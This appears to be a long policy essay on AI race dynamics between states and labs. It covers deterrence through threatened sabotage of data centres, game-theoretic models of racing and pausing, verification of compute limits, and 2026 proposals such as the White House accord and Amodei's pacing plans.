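1. A state that built a superintelligence and controlled it could dominate its rivals. If it lost control, everyone would be in danger.
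2. Its rivals would suffer in either case, so they would rather sabotage the project than wait.
3. Sabotage is relatively easy, and protecting a giant data centre is very hard.
4. States know this, so they hold back.

They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side dares to attack because the other could destroy it in return. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also describes such a standoff as a possible default, and notes that the standoff might not require any actual attacks, because states could police themselves to avoid provoking one.

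Hendrycks and colleagues set out a ladder of increasingly serious actions. The last column is a rough judgement of what the victim would notice.

| Step | Examples | Would the victim notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages and devices | Often not |
| Covert sabotage | Degrading a training run, making chips fail more often | Perhaps, after a delay |
| Open cyberattack | Deleting code, disrupting a data centre's power | Yes, but perhaps not who did it |
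| Physical attack | Striking data centres or their power plants | Yes |
| Wider hostilities | Striking many data centres, threatening other assets | Yes |

They doubt that physical attacks would be necessary, but think nobody could defend against them. Data centres above ground can't withstand hypersonic missiles. Building underground would take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Spies and hackers could still get in, and a rival could attack during construction.

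*Superintelligence Strategy* uses the same reasoning to argue against an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, which a congressional commission on China had proposed. It argues that satellites would easily spot the project and that China would have a strong incentive to sabotage it before it succeeded.

A visible lead thus has opposite effects in the two kinds of preemption. In the patent race, the follower drops out to save its money. A state that thinks second place could mean subjugation can't simply leave the market, so it may respond to a rival's lead by attacking.

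### Detection and attribution

The threat works only if a rival can recognise a dangerous project in time. Hendrycks and colleagues think that spying would be fairly easy and that a single undisclosed flaw in Slack or the iPhone would give an intelligence agency access to most AI companies. Arbel and Tokson also consider private companies' data centres easier targets than nuclear secrets.

But reading a company's messages may not reveal how close it is to superintelligence. Even with inside access, METR could only roughly estimate Anthropic's acceleration. A foreign agency would have to make a harder judgement with less help, and by mistake it could attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

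Hendrycks and colleagues reply that states can use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. They suggest that AI systems could eventually examine a site's code and report only whether the site was following the rules, which would protect its secrets. That would turn deterrence into monitoring by agreement, though they call the idea speculative.

They also want states to leave everyday AI services alone and attack only destabilising projects. That is difficult when a company uses the same chips for research and for serving customers, as Anthropic does. An attack that stopped the company's research could also cut off its customers.

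Attribution is a problem at the lower steps of the ladder. Training runs often go wrong unpredictably, and Hendrycks and colleagues see this as useful cover for sabotage. But a government that blames a bug for its failed project learns nothing about its rival's resolve and will probably try again. A government could also blame its rival for an ordinary failure and retaliate. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn, when discussing AI-assisted cyberattacks on power grids and water systems, that hard-to-trace attacks make escalation between great powers more likely.

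Their answer is for each side to publicize its readiness to sabotage and the steps it would take. This should help both sides understand an open attack, but it helps much less with a covert one, where the victim has to work out whether anyone attacked at all.

### Escalation

Ordinary sabotage threatens a state only with the loss of its project, not with ruin as nuclear deterrence does, so it is a weaker deterrent if success would be very valuable. Suppose success would be worth 20 times what the project cost. A government that weighed only those two amounts would go ahead unless it thought sabotage had more than a 95% chance of working. If sabotage also brought retaliation that did as much harm as success would do good, a 48% chance would deter it. The calculation leaves out the danger of losing control of the AI, which should make any government more cautious.

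Stronger punishment makes deterrence more reliable but brings the two sides closer to war. Hendrycks and colleagues put threats against non-AI assets at the top of their escalation ladder, and propose several ways to limit the danger. States could develop better cyberattacks so that they don't need missiles, and build data centres far from cities. They could also agree not to fortify the data centres, much as the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defences so that each superpower stayed vulnerable to the other.

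Arbel and Tokson are less confident that a crisis would stay limited. They think that if a country seemed close to an AI weapon that could neutralise its rival's defences, the rival might strike with the weapons it had, perhaps including nuclear ones, rather than wait. A preventive attack is more tempting when delay would make it harder, so even a rumour that a rival was moving its chips underground could provoke one. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this danger, so they want a formal agreement against fortification.

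### Scattered chips and surviving ideas

MAIM fits the control account well. Hendrycks and colleagues call compute the dominant factor in AI performance, and rivals can see and damage chips in large data centres. Large training runs also favour keeping chips close together, because the chips must constantly exchange data.

Other AI work is easier to spread across many sites, including many of the smaller experiments that labs run before a final training run. A project that used thousands of copies of a model to do research could in principle divide some of the work among them. Hendrycks and colleagues say satellites can easily find undeclared data centres, though CSIS thinks China could hide some inside industrial sites.

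Nobody knows how many chips an attacker would have to find. The gap between Epoch AI's low and high estimates of the compute smuggled into China is about 16 times the compute at Huawei's Horinger data centre. Most of these chips probably do ordinary work, but an attacker couldn't be sure. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that AI development may become less centralised in the distant future and suggest that inspections could help then.

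Bombing a data centre doesn't destroy what a rival already knows, because the published papers, the researchers who work elsewhere and any copies of the model's weights stored at other sites survive. Once a model is finished, its owner can run a copy in another data centre, so an attack meant to stop a model has to come before training ends.

The attacker mainly gains time. A large American data centre usually takes 18 to 24 months to build. If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, the victim could match the lost project after that delay with about a thirtieth to a hundredth of the compute. If the requirement only halves each year, the bottom of Epoch AI's range, the victim would still need a quarter to a third as much. Smaller projects are harder to find, so each round of sabotage would probably be more difficult than the last.

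A delay could still be useful. Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect the standoff to last for decades, and hope states will use it to agree on inspections. But if the innovation account is right and a new method could make superintelligence possible with modest compute, there might be no large data centre to watch or attack.

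## Cooperation models: when rivals can stop together

Rivals who fear each other's AI projects can agree to slow down instead of sabotaging them. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, a questioner asked Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, if he would support a pause that all his competitors were sure to join. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei agreed, but thought a mutual slowdown would be very hard to enforce. Fudenberg and Koh quote the exchange in *Racing to Ruin* and try to explain the difficulty, which they trace to two different games the labs might be playing.

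### Two games with the same prize

Suppose two labs each choose whether to stop or keep racing. If both stop, they share the market and get 50 each. If only one races, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. If both race, they again get 50 each. But if anyone races, there is some chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. With a 10% chance of disaster, the expected payoffs are as follows (lab A's first):

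| | B stops | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 50, 50 | 18, 72 |
| A races | 72, 18 | 45, 45 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each lab does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 45, although they would each get 50 if both stopped. Promises to stop don't help, because each lab would gain by breaking its own.

Now raise the chance of disaster to 50%:

| | B stops | B races |
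|---|---|---|
| A stops | 50, 50 | 10, 40 |
| A races | 40, 10 | 25, 25 |

This is an assurance game, in which A wants to stop if B stops and race if B races. Nobody gains by cheating on an agreement to stop, but a side that stops alone does worse than if it had raced, so A should stop only if it thinks B is more than 60% likely to stop. If the chance of disaster were 75%, A would need only 20% confidence.

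With these payoffs, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game once the chance of disaster passes 37.5%. Labs then mainly need good information about each other, rather than the penalty for racing that a prisoner's dilemma requires. Hassabis's answer fits both games, because each lab prefers a joint pause to a joint race in either one. It would be more useful to know whether his company would stay paused once its rivals had paused.

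### The security dilemma

In a security dilemma, one side's defensive measures look threatening to the other and provoke a response. This can turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose lab A builds spare data centres in case lab B breaks their agreement. Those data centres would also let A race ahead if B kept its word. If they raise A's payoff for racing alone from 40 to 55, A now prefers to race even when B stops. If B does the same, both labs are in a prisoner's dilemma, even though each wanted only to protect itself.

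Precautions can also undermine cooperation without changing the payoffs. If B takes A's building work as a sign that A will race, B's confidence that A will hold back may fall below 60%, and B will race too. The problem would be milder if B could tell precautions from preparation for a race, but a data centre looks much the same in either case.

### How far two watchful rivals go

*Racing to Ruin* replaces the single choice with a race over time:

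- Two firms improve their technology at the same steady speed until they stop, and a firm that stops can't start again.
- A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's.
- While either firm is still developing, a disaster can end both firms' profits for good. The hazard, or rate at which disaster arrives, depends only on the more advanced firm's technology, and it never falls as that technology improves.
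- Once both have stopped, the danger is over and they keep earning from what they have built.

Let π(x, y) be the profit of a firm at level x whose rival is at level y, and let λ(x) be the hazard. A firm level with its rival is willing to stop, provided the rival stops too, once

∂ ln π(x, y) / ∂x ≤ λ(x), at x = y.

The left side is the proportional rate at which further development would raise the firm's profit if its rival stood still. The right side is the rate at which the firm risks losing everything. Early on, the left side is larger, so the firm continues.

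The race goes no further than the level at which the two sides first become equal, as long as each firm sees at once when the other stops. Suppose both firms have reached that level and A stops. B sees this and stops too, because further development is no longer worth the danger to B while A stands still. A can work this out in advance, so it has no reason to go on. The argument also works with more than two firms.

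One of Fudenberg and Koh's examples shows how high the bound can be. The firms compete for shares of a growing market. When they are level, a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 0.8, of which 0.5 comes from taking its rival's share. The hazard starts at 0.2 and grows at a rate of 0.4. Their formulas then give these results:

| | Level at which the more advanced firm stops | Chance that disaster comes first |
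|---|---|---|
| Binding agreement on a common stopping point | 1.0 | 22% |
| Lower bound without an agreement | 1.9 | 44% |
| Upper bound without an agreement | 3.5 | 78% |

A binding agreement would stop the firms much earlier because neither gains market share when both advance together. Between levels 1.0 and 3.5, they are in something like a prisoner's dilemma, since both would be better off stopping but each gains by continuing. Beyond 3.5, they are in an assurance game, which perfect observation solves, but by then disaster has probably already happened.

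Firms can reverse a real pause, which weakens the upper bound. Fudenberg and Koh note that if firms can resume development, the threat of resuming could keep a race going past the bound, but it could also support an earlier stop. The result also changes if existing technology stays dangerous after development ends. A higher but constant hazard then prolongs the race, because firms that already expect to lose everything have less to protect.

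### When news of a stop arrives late

Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a random delay. Until the news arrives, the firm that stopped loses ground and still faces the danger its rival creates. If the average delay is long enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, meaning neither firm can gain by changing course alone. With a shorter delay, both firms eventually stop, but each would rather stop second, so they may keep racing past the upper bound. The expected overshoot shrinks towards zero as detection gets faster.

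In their numerical example, disaster arrives after one unit of time on average if the firms keep racing. Each firm values both stopping at 10 times its current profit, and racing forever at 1.2 times. Racing forever is an equilibrium only if news that one firm has stopped takes more than 15 units of time on average to reach the other. In this example, firms that trusted each other to act sensibly would hardly need monitoring.

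They need much more when they doubt each other. Fudenberg and Koh add a chance that the rival is a type that will never stop, whatever the danger. With the same numbers and an average delay of two units, the outcome depends on how likely each firm thinks it is that the other is willing to stop:

| Trust in the rival | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below 8.7% | Both race until disaster in every equilibrium |
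| 8.7% to 17.4% | Two willing firms may stop immediately or race forever |
| Above 17.4% | There is a limit on the chance that two willing firms race forever, which is 4.4% when trust is 50% |

These thresholds are low because stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing. If firms thought the danger was smaller, they would need more trust.

Faster detection can make cooperation harder. Suppose trust is 8.3% and the firms plan to stop on an agreed date. Each is tempted to keep going until it can confirm that the other has stopped. When detection is slow, waiting for confirmation means a long exposure to disaster, so stopping on the agreed date is better. When detection is faster, waiting is less dangerous, so both firms wait and neither stops. When detection is very fast, a firm can risk stopping first because a willing rival will soon follow.

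| Average delay | Outcome at 8.3% trust |
|---|---|
| 4 units | Stopping immediately and racing forever are both equilibria |
| 1 unit | Both firms race forever |
| Half a unit | Stopping first can pay, but the chance of racing forever may still be as high as 90% |

The harmful range runs from about 2.3 units down to 0.56. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore destroy an informal understanding between rivals who barely trust each other, while a large improvement would help. The model's numbers aren't estimates for real labs, so they don't show whether any real proposal falls in that range.

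### Keeping pace with safety

Labs can also slow down without stopping. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any time, from 0 to a maximum of 1. Safety research advances at a constant speed g, which is less than 1. Disaster can happen only if the more advanced firm's technology gets ahead of safety research. The firms can race at full speed or "pace", which means advancing no faster than safety allows.

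Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. The effective hazard is the constant hazard that would make racing worth as much to the firms as it is with the model's changing hazard. The main result divides the possibilities into three ranges, shown here with an example in which α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5:

| Effective hazard | In the example | What the firms can do in equilibrium |
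|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Race, but not pace together permanently |
| Between the two limits | 0.5 to 1 | Race or pace |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pace, but not always race |

The middle range is an assurance game. In one case Fudenberg and Koh work out, a firm with a small lead slows down until its rival catches up. If the rival then slows too, both are safe. If the rival keeps racing, the leader ends up with about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start. This small loss is enough to keep a leader racing if it expects its rival to do the same.

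When the hazard is below the lower limit, each firm earns more if both race than if both pace, so neither would want an agreement to slow down. The public might want one, because the model counts only the firms' lost profits, not the harm a disaster would do to everyone else. Even when the hazard is high, the leader may race if safety has already fallen far behind, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long.

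Hidden models make pacing harder. A firm that can keep a new model secret for a time L before releasing it can build a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival notices. In the example, with a constant hazard of 0.9 whenever technology is ahead of safety, pacing works only if L is at most 0.61 units of time. With a hazard of 0.6, the limit is 0.09. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside each company could shorten this period of secrecy, which matters because Anthropic's strongest models are internal and hidden from its rivals.

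Faster safety research lowers both limits in this model, so it favours pacing. In Gan's model, it makes labs go faster. When safety research becomes 25% more productive, racing labs raise the share of their compute spent on capability research from 50% to 61%. The chance of catastrophe still falls from 75% to 66%, but it would have fallen to 63% if they hadn't sped up. The models differ because Fudenberg and Koh assume there is a safe speed, which rises as safety improves. Gan's labs face some danger at any speed, and better safety makes going faster less dangerous. Whether safety research slows the race may therefore depend on whether a lab can recognise a safe speed and stay within it.

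### What inspectors can count

Both of Fudenberg and Koh's models assume that firms eventually see what their rivals have done. In practice, hardware is easier to observe than ideas. Inspectors can compare sales records with the chips on site and check meter readings against what a company has declared, but they can't tell from outside that a lab has found a way to train the same model with a third of the compute.

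An agreement is therefore easier to verify if the control account is right and compute largely determines capability. But counting declared chips would not be enough, because a company wouldn't declare smuggled ones, and inspectors would also need to know whether the declared chips were serving customers or training a new model.

Algorithmic progress, meanwhile, steadily weakens any limit set in compute. Suppose governments wanted to ban models more capable than today's methods can produce with 5 × 10^26 operations, about the size of the largest known training run. At the speed assumed earlier for Kimi K3, a run that size takes roughly 100,000 H100s about 100 days. As methods improve, fewer chips can do the same job:

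| Time after the agreement | If efficiency doubles each year | If it rises tenfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
| One year | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| Two years | 25,000 | 1,000 |

Epoch AI's best guess is that the compute needed to train a model of a given capability falls tenfold each year, and the low end of its range is twofold. At the tenfold rate, inspectors who start by looking for a few enormous sites would have to find clusters of 1,000 chips within two years. By then, a fixed limit of 5 × 10^26 operations would allow a model that would have needed a hundred times as much compute at the start.

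Governments could lower the compute limit each year to offset algorithmic progress, but they would have to guess how fast algorithms will improve. If they assumed efficiency would double each year and it instead rose tenfold, after two years the limit would allow 25 times as much effective compute as they intended. A compute limit would probably slow algorithmic progress too, because labs need chips for experiments and some methods help only in large training runs. Nobody has reliably estimated how large this slowdown would be.

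A limit on capability wouldn't weaken in this way. But enforcing it requires someone to test the models, including unreleased ones. A government can order domestic companies to allow this testing, but it would need a foreign rival's consent to test its models.

### The attempts of 2026

Several groups tried to slow or control AI development in 2026. The models are a basis for comparing what each attempt limits, what rivals could see, and whether it binds anyone.

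| Attempt | Limit on speed | What rivals could see | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July employee letter | None, but asks for tools to set the pace | More, if someone builds the tools | No |
| White House accord | None | Little, since audits needn't be public | No |
| US-China talks | None announced | Reports of AI incidents | No published commitment on speed |
| Amodei's November proposals | Waiting period and capability thresholds | Outside evaluators inside every frontier lab | Yes, for American labs, if Congress agrees |
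| Britain's proposed compact | None in the outline | Risks, incidents and independent checks | Not yet negotiated |

By mid-September, 1,386 people from frontier AI companies had signed the July letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. The letter asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace AI development, but it did not commit any of the signatories' employers to slow down. The request is sensible if the labs are in an assurance game, where better information may be enough for them to cooperate.

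In September, Amodei went further and wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk agreed, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). President Trump dismissed the calls and described the claim that AI would destroy the world as a "hoax".

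David Sacks replied that Anthropic and OpenAI should simply slow down, since they have a duopoly at the frontier and need nobody's permission (Townhall, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, 2026). *Racing to Ruin* partly supports this argument. It finds that two firms that can see each other's progress and trust each other will stop without a government, though perhaps much too late. But Sacks's argument assumes that only two labs matter. In Gan's model of three labs, one lab's restraint achieves about a quarter of what a common rule would. Open coordination could also create legal problems, since Sacks objected to suspending antitrust law so that the labs could "form a cartel".

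On September 29, Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It asks each company for four layers of protection:

- controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team that checks these controls
- an independent outside auditor
- a committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

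NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) notes that the accord has no penalties and doesn't specify who will choose the auditors. Trump called it "morally binding".

Gan thinks the accord won't slow development because it leaves each lab free to decide how much compute to put into capability research. A lab gains as much from going faster as it did before, and making the four layers compulsory wouldn't change that. The audits could still reduce danger by improving safety, and in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* faster safety progress also makes pacing easier to sustain. But the accord doesn't require companies to publish audit results, so a lab wanting to slow down would learn little about whether its rivals were doing the same.

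At the signing, Trump described a contest that leaves little room for agreement. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* quotes him as saying, "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," and adding that there would probably be no second place. A government that believes this puts a very high value on racing while its rival stops, which turns an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma.

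Talks between the United States and China have increased contact but produced few firm commitments. Axios reported in September that the two countries had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, December 2026). In its account, China called for AI to remain under human control. VOA reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks mentioned it.

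An incident channel could prevent one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. It wouldn't show whether either side had slowed down, and the two governments haven't said what slowing down would mean. If Kyle Chan is right that Beijing cares less than American labs about reaching AGI first, China might be easier to persuade than many Americans assume. Sacks, however, thinks China is very unlikely to join a global agreement.

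### Amodei's proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

Amodei's November proposals come closest to meeting the cooperation models' conditions, though only for American companies. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out principles for a law, which Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises. Frontier labs would have to assess each new frontier model's risks when they began training it, when they began using it internally, and before they released it. All of them would have to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Regulators could block a dangerous model's training, internal use or release.

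Two of the measures would limit speed directly. A lab would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors, except for safety work. The law would also block models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Amodei prefers this to a limit on compute, but doesn't propose specific thresholds.

Anthropic has itself delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, and it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving future models. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. If self-improvement takes only six more generations of Claude to run its course, as Häggström supposes, the waiting periods would add 12 weeks in total, while the proposed legal minimum would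 add 12 to 18 months.

Amodei describes Anthropic's measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, which makes them weak signals to a rival deciding whether to stop. Still, a leader that waits while others catch up is doing what Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy requires, and a six-week delay lets it find out whether anyone responds without giving up much time.

Sacks said the September campaign might be a "bid for regulatory capture", an attempt by companies to shape rules for their own benefit. Axios reported in December that he had made the same accusation about the November plan. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* had argued in October that new competitors couldn't afford to comply with such rules. It also pointed to links between Anthropic and METR, the kind of organization most likely to serve as an evaluator. METR's funders include Open Philanthropy,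 whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president.

The November plan answers part of this objection because it would apply only to frontier companies and leave them liable for harm. The waiting period would also burden the lab with the strongest model most, and that may well be Anthropic. But newcomers would face the rules as soon as they reached the frontier, and slowing everyone could help the current leaders stay ahead.

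These models give reason to think that the critics and Amodei could both be right. In *Racing to Ruin*, firms that stop together avoid disaster and keep profiting from their existing technology, which is also what a cartel would want. Showing that Anthropic would benefit from a slowdown therefore doesn't show that the danger is invented. But that benefit is a good reason to have someone other than the labs choose the evaluators and set the thresholds.

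Other politicians want stronger measures. The Frontier Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July, would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar responded to Amodei's essay by repeating his call for a permanent ban on AI too powerful for humans to control. Amodei thinks a complete halt is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

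Britain wants to bring more countries into an agreement. In a November 30 statement, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He plans to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Disclosure and independent checks could give governments some of the information they need in an assurance game. If the United States and China are in a prisoner's dilemma instead, the compact would also need a limit on development and a penalty for breaking it.

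## How the three strategies interfere with one another

A government or a lab can race to win, preempt its rivals, or agree with them to slow down. Most proposals mix these strategies, and a measure that helps one can undermine another.

### Chip denial and the offer of an agreement

Dario Amodei wants both to restrict China's access to chips and to slow AI development. He calls for the United States to coordinate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also wants curbs on chipmaking equipment and stronger protection against model theft and distillation. He rejects any slowdown that would let China overtake the United States and its allies.

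When ChinaTalk asked Amodei in February 2025 how he reconciled export controls with his warnings about a race, he said the two "aren't really opposed". He worried about the United States and China being equally matched, because a country that spent months on safety might then fall behind, whereas one with a comfortable lead could take that time. In June 2026 he listed chip controls among policies that "preserve optionality" or prepare for faster action later. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called chips and chipmaking tools the most significant factor within American control that could let China close the gap.

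Alvin Graylin thinks this combination is self-defeating. In the Asia Society essay he writes that "every diplomatic channel closed over chips is a safety conversation not happening." He compares the situation to a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a hare alone. Each needs assurance that the other will cooperate, so they need to talk before they set out. Graylin would narrow the controls to military uses and threats such as biological weapons, and open talks on safety. He accepts that some controls might gain time if a war broke out.

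Graylin's comparison is flawed because his stag is a superintelligence that promises permanent dominance, and two rivals can't both dominate. He also argues that the two countries play many rounds, so each can reward or punish the other's behaviour. But that works only while both expect more rounds, and a government that expected AI to give it a permanent victory wouldn't expect any.

Whether chip denial helps or hurts an agreement depends partly on what happens to the controls afterwards. In the assurance game from the cooperation models, played by countries A and B with a 50% chance of disaster and no controls, B should stop if it is more than 60% confident that A will. Suppose A's restrictions on B's chips reduce B's market share from 50 to 30 if both race and from 80 to 70 if only B races, before allowing for disaster. B still gets 20 if only A races.

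- If A lifts the controls once both stop, B gets 50 from stopping together and needs only 25% confidence.
- If A keeps the controls, B gets 30 from stopping together. Racing while A stops is worth 35, so B races however much it trusts A.

A deal is therefore easier if A is willing to trade its controls away, and may be impossible if A will keep them regardless. B may still stop under permanent controls if it fears disaster enough. At a 60% chance of disaster, it would do so if it were at least 67% confident in A. "Holding the line" sounds like permanent controls, but Washington has bargained with its controls before. In 2025 it suspended its rule on companies' subsidiaries as China suspended its wider limits on rare earths.

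The evidence on how Beijing interprets the combination is mixed. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which called Amodei's September plan an attempt to curb China's AI "through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". That fits Graylin's warning. But China agreed to an AI dialogue the same month, and Xi discussed AI with Trump the week Washington tightened its rules on remote access to chips. Chip denial hasn't ended the talks, though they have produced no published limit on speed.

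### Inspection and sabotage

Rivals who want to stop together each need to see what the other is doing. Amodei calls outside evaluators with employee-like access "the key step for *verifiability*".

A state that fears attack has an interest in protecting and concealing its AI work. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay in Foreign Affairs, Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman (2026) consider a future in which the United States and China race for a superintelligence that is hard to copy. In that future, Sullivan and Feldman would protect data centres and model weights against theft and sabotage, and might adopt the secrecy of a military programme. They also suggest an agreement on mutual restraint, but admit that it would be difficult to verify. Secrecy is one reason verification would be difficult.

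Sabotage is a plausible danger. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang write that the United States might rationally threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centres if Beijing were close to superintelligence, and that it should expect similar threats from its rivals. Inspectors add little to what satellites already show about where the large sites are, but if they report which site is training the most advanced model and how far the run has got, an attacker can use that information to decide where and when to strike.

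Hendrycks and colleagues would limit this problem by having inspections reveal only whether a site is obeying the rules. That protects an honest state from a rival that wants only to enforce the agreement, but less so from one that wants the lead for itself, because even a list of sites to inspect shows which ones matter. Amodei's evaluators largely avoid the conflict, but only because they work inside American companies and publish with redactions. Beijing would learn little from them that it could use for an attack or that would persuade it to stop.

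Tracking exported chips raises the same problem. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that a measure in the annual defence bill would require a way to track advanced chips sent abroad. Nvidia is already making cloud customers outside the United States adopt software that can locate its processors for American audits. These records could help verify an agreement. They would also give Washington information about where other countries' computing power is, without giving those countries the same information about the United States.

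### Publishing findings

Immediate publication slows the labs in Gan's model because none of them can get ahead. But the model covers only domestic labs, and foreign rivals could also read the findings unless there were some way to stop them.

Amodei wants companies to publish safety methods so that others can adopt them, but to guard their models against theft and unauthorised distillation. Graylin worries much less about sharing. Chinese labs usually publish their models and methods, so he expects most of their advances to reach American models quickly. He also thinks American labs should release comparable open models.

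The two accounts of AI competition give different reasons to doubt that publishing would slow the race. The labs Gan describes share a single frontier, so none of them can win through scale. But if compute decides who leads, a lab with more chips can still build a better model from the same published methods. The leader then loses little by publishing, but the prize remains. If ideas decide who leads, publishing removes the prize, but it also gives a foreign rival the leader's whole advantage. Publishing would therefore slow the race most when the leader has the most to lose from it.

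### Spending a lead

Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for safety research. The size of its lead over China limits how much of that time the United States can create alone. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he called Anthropic's six-week training delay "very substantial" because the leading American labs usually stay within a few months of each other and their lead over China seldom exceeds six to 12 months. If China kept going at full speed, one such delay would use up 12% to 23% of that lead.

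Anthropic hopes to raise the industry's standards by leading carefully and setting an example, but Amodei acknowledges that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to raise standards, which leads others to race too. He considers those standards woefully inadequate, so he doesn't think they justify the racing. Amodei also accepts that a company can raise standards from second place, though less powerfully, which weakens the argument that it needs to lead.

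Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react to the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. A larger American lead could make caution easier for Washington and sabotage more attractive to Beijing.

China also can't tell in advance how Washington will use a lead. Sullivan and Feldman suggest that a United States far ahead of its rivals could slow down for safety, but they also discuss using a brief lead to stop others from reaching superintelligence. An American promise to slow down would be more believable if it were binding.

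### The Foreign Affairs framework

Sullivan was President Biden's national security adviser while the government was introducing its chip controls. Feldman is a law student at Yale who previously built AI systems for the government. They argue that people who disagree about AI strategy are often assuming different futures, and they sort those futures with three questions:

1. Does AI progress lead to superintelligence, or does it level off for a long time at abilities that are impressive but uneven?
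2. Is it easy or hard to catch up with a breakthrough?
3. Is China racing to the frontier, or mainly planning to copy and apply what others discover?

Two answers to each question give eight possible worlds.

| World | Superintelligence? | Catching up | Is China racing? | Main advice for the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Hard | Yes | Mobilise, keep secrets, tighten chip controls as far as possible, seek mutual restraint |
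| 2 | Yes | Hard | No | Protect the lead and let safety keep up |
| 3 | Yes | Easy | Yes | Race defensively and prepare for AI-enabled attacks |
| 4 | Yes | Easy | No | Consider holding back, or use a short lead to build defences |
| 5 | No | Hard | Yes | Invest steadily, keep chip controls, spread American systems early |
| 6 | No | Hard | No | Use a comfortable lead for safety and broad prosperity |
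| 7 | No | Easy | Yes | Sell widely, and perhaps release safe models openly |
| 8 | No | Easy | No | Make American and allied systems the world's default |

Sullivan and Feldman advise officials to choose the world they consider most likely and test each policy against it. They then advise checking what the policy would do in the most dangerous worlds and whether officials could reverse it. They don't predict which world will arrive.

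The value of chip controls varies widely across the worlds in the table. In World 7 they bring less benefit and could even hurt American sales abroad. In World 3 their value depends on why catching up is easy. They are essentially useless if China has good chips of its own, but can still delay it if it is catching up through distillation, theft or shared methods.

The framework's main limitation is that policy can change the answers to its questions. Sullivan and Feldman recognise that export controls make catching up harder, and that China's decision to race depends on how fast it thinks AI is progressing. A government that adopts the policies for World 1 because it fears a Chinese race may therefore help start one. The framework also has no question about how dangerous superintelligence would be, although Sullivan and Feldman suggest adding one if superintelligence comes within reach. In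 the cooperation models, that danger largely determines whether rivals should want to stop.

### What each strategy needs

The innovation and control accounts mostly affect the answer to the second of the three questions, how hard it is to catch up. If ideas decide who leads, catching up is easy once they spread, but if chips decide, it is hard for anyone who can't get them. Each strategy therefore requires different things under the two accounts.

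| Strategy | If ideas decide | If control of inputs decides |
|---|---|---|
| Race to win | Discoveries stay secret long enough to bring in customers or lead to the next discovery | The leader keeps getting more chips, and its controls keep most of them from the rival |
| Preempt | The rival sees the lead but can't copy the method, or the attacker can set back its research despite published papers and scattered experts | The leader's capacity convinces the rival to quit, or the attacker can find the rival's main sites before training ends |
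| Cooperate | Each side can examine the other's unreleased models and research | Each side can count the other's chips, and the limit tightens as methods improve |

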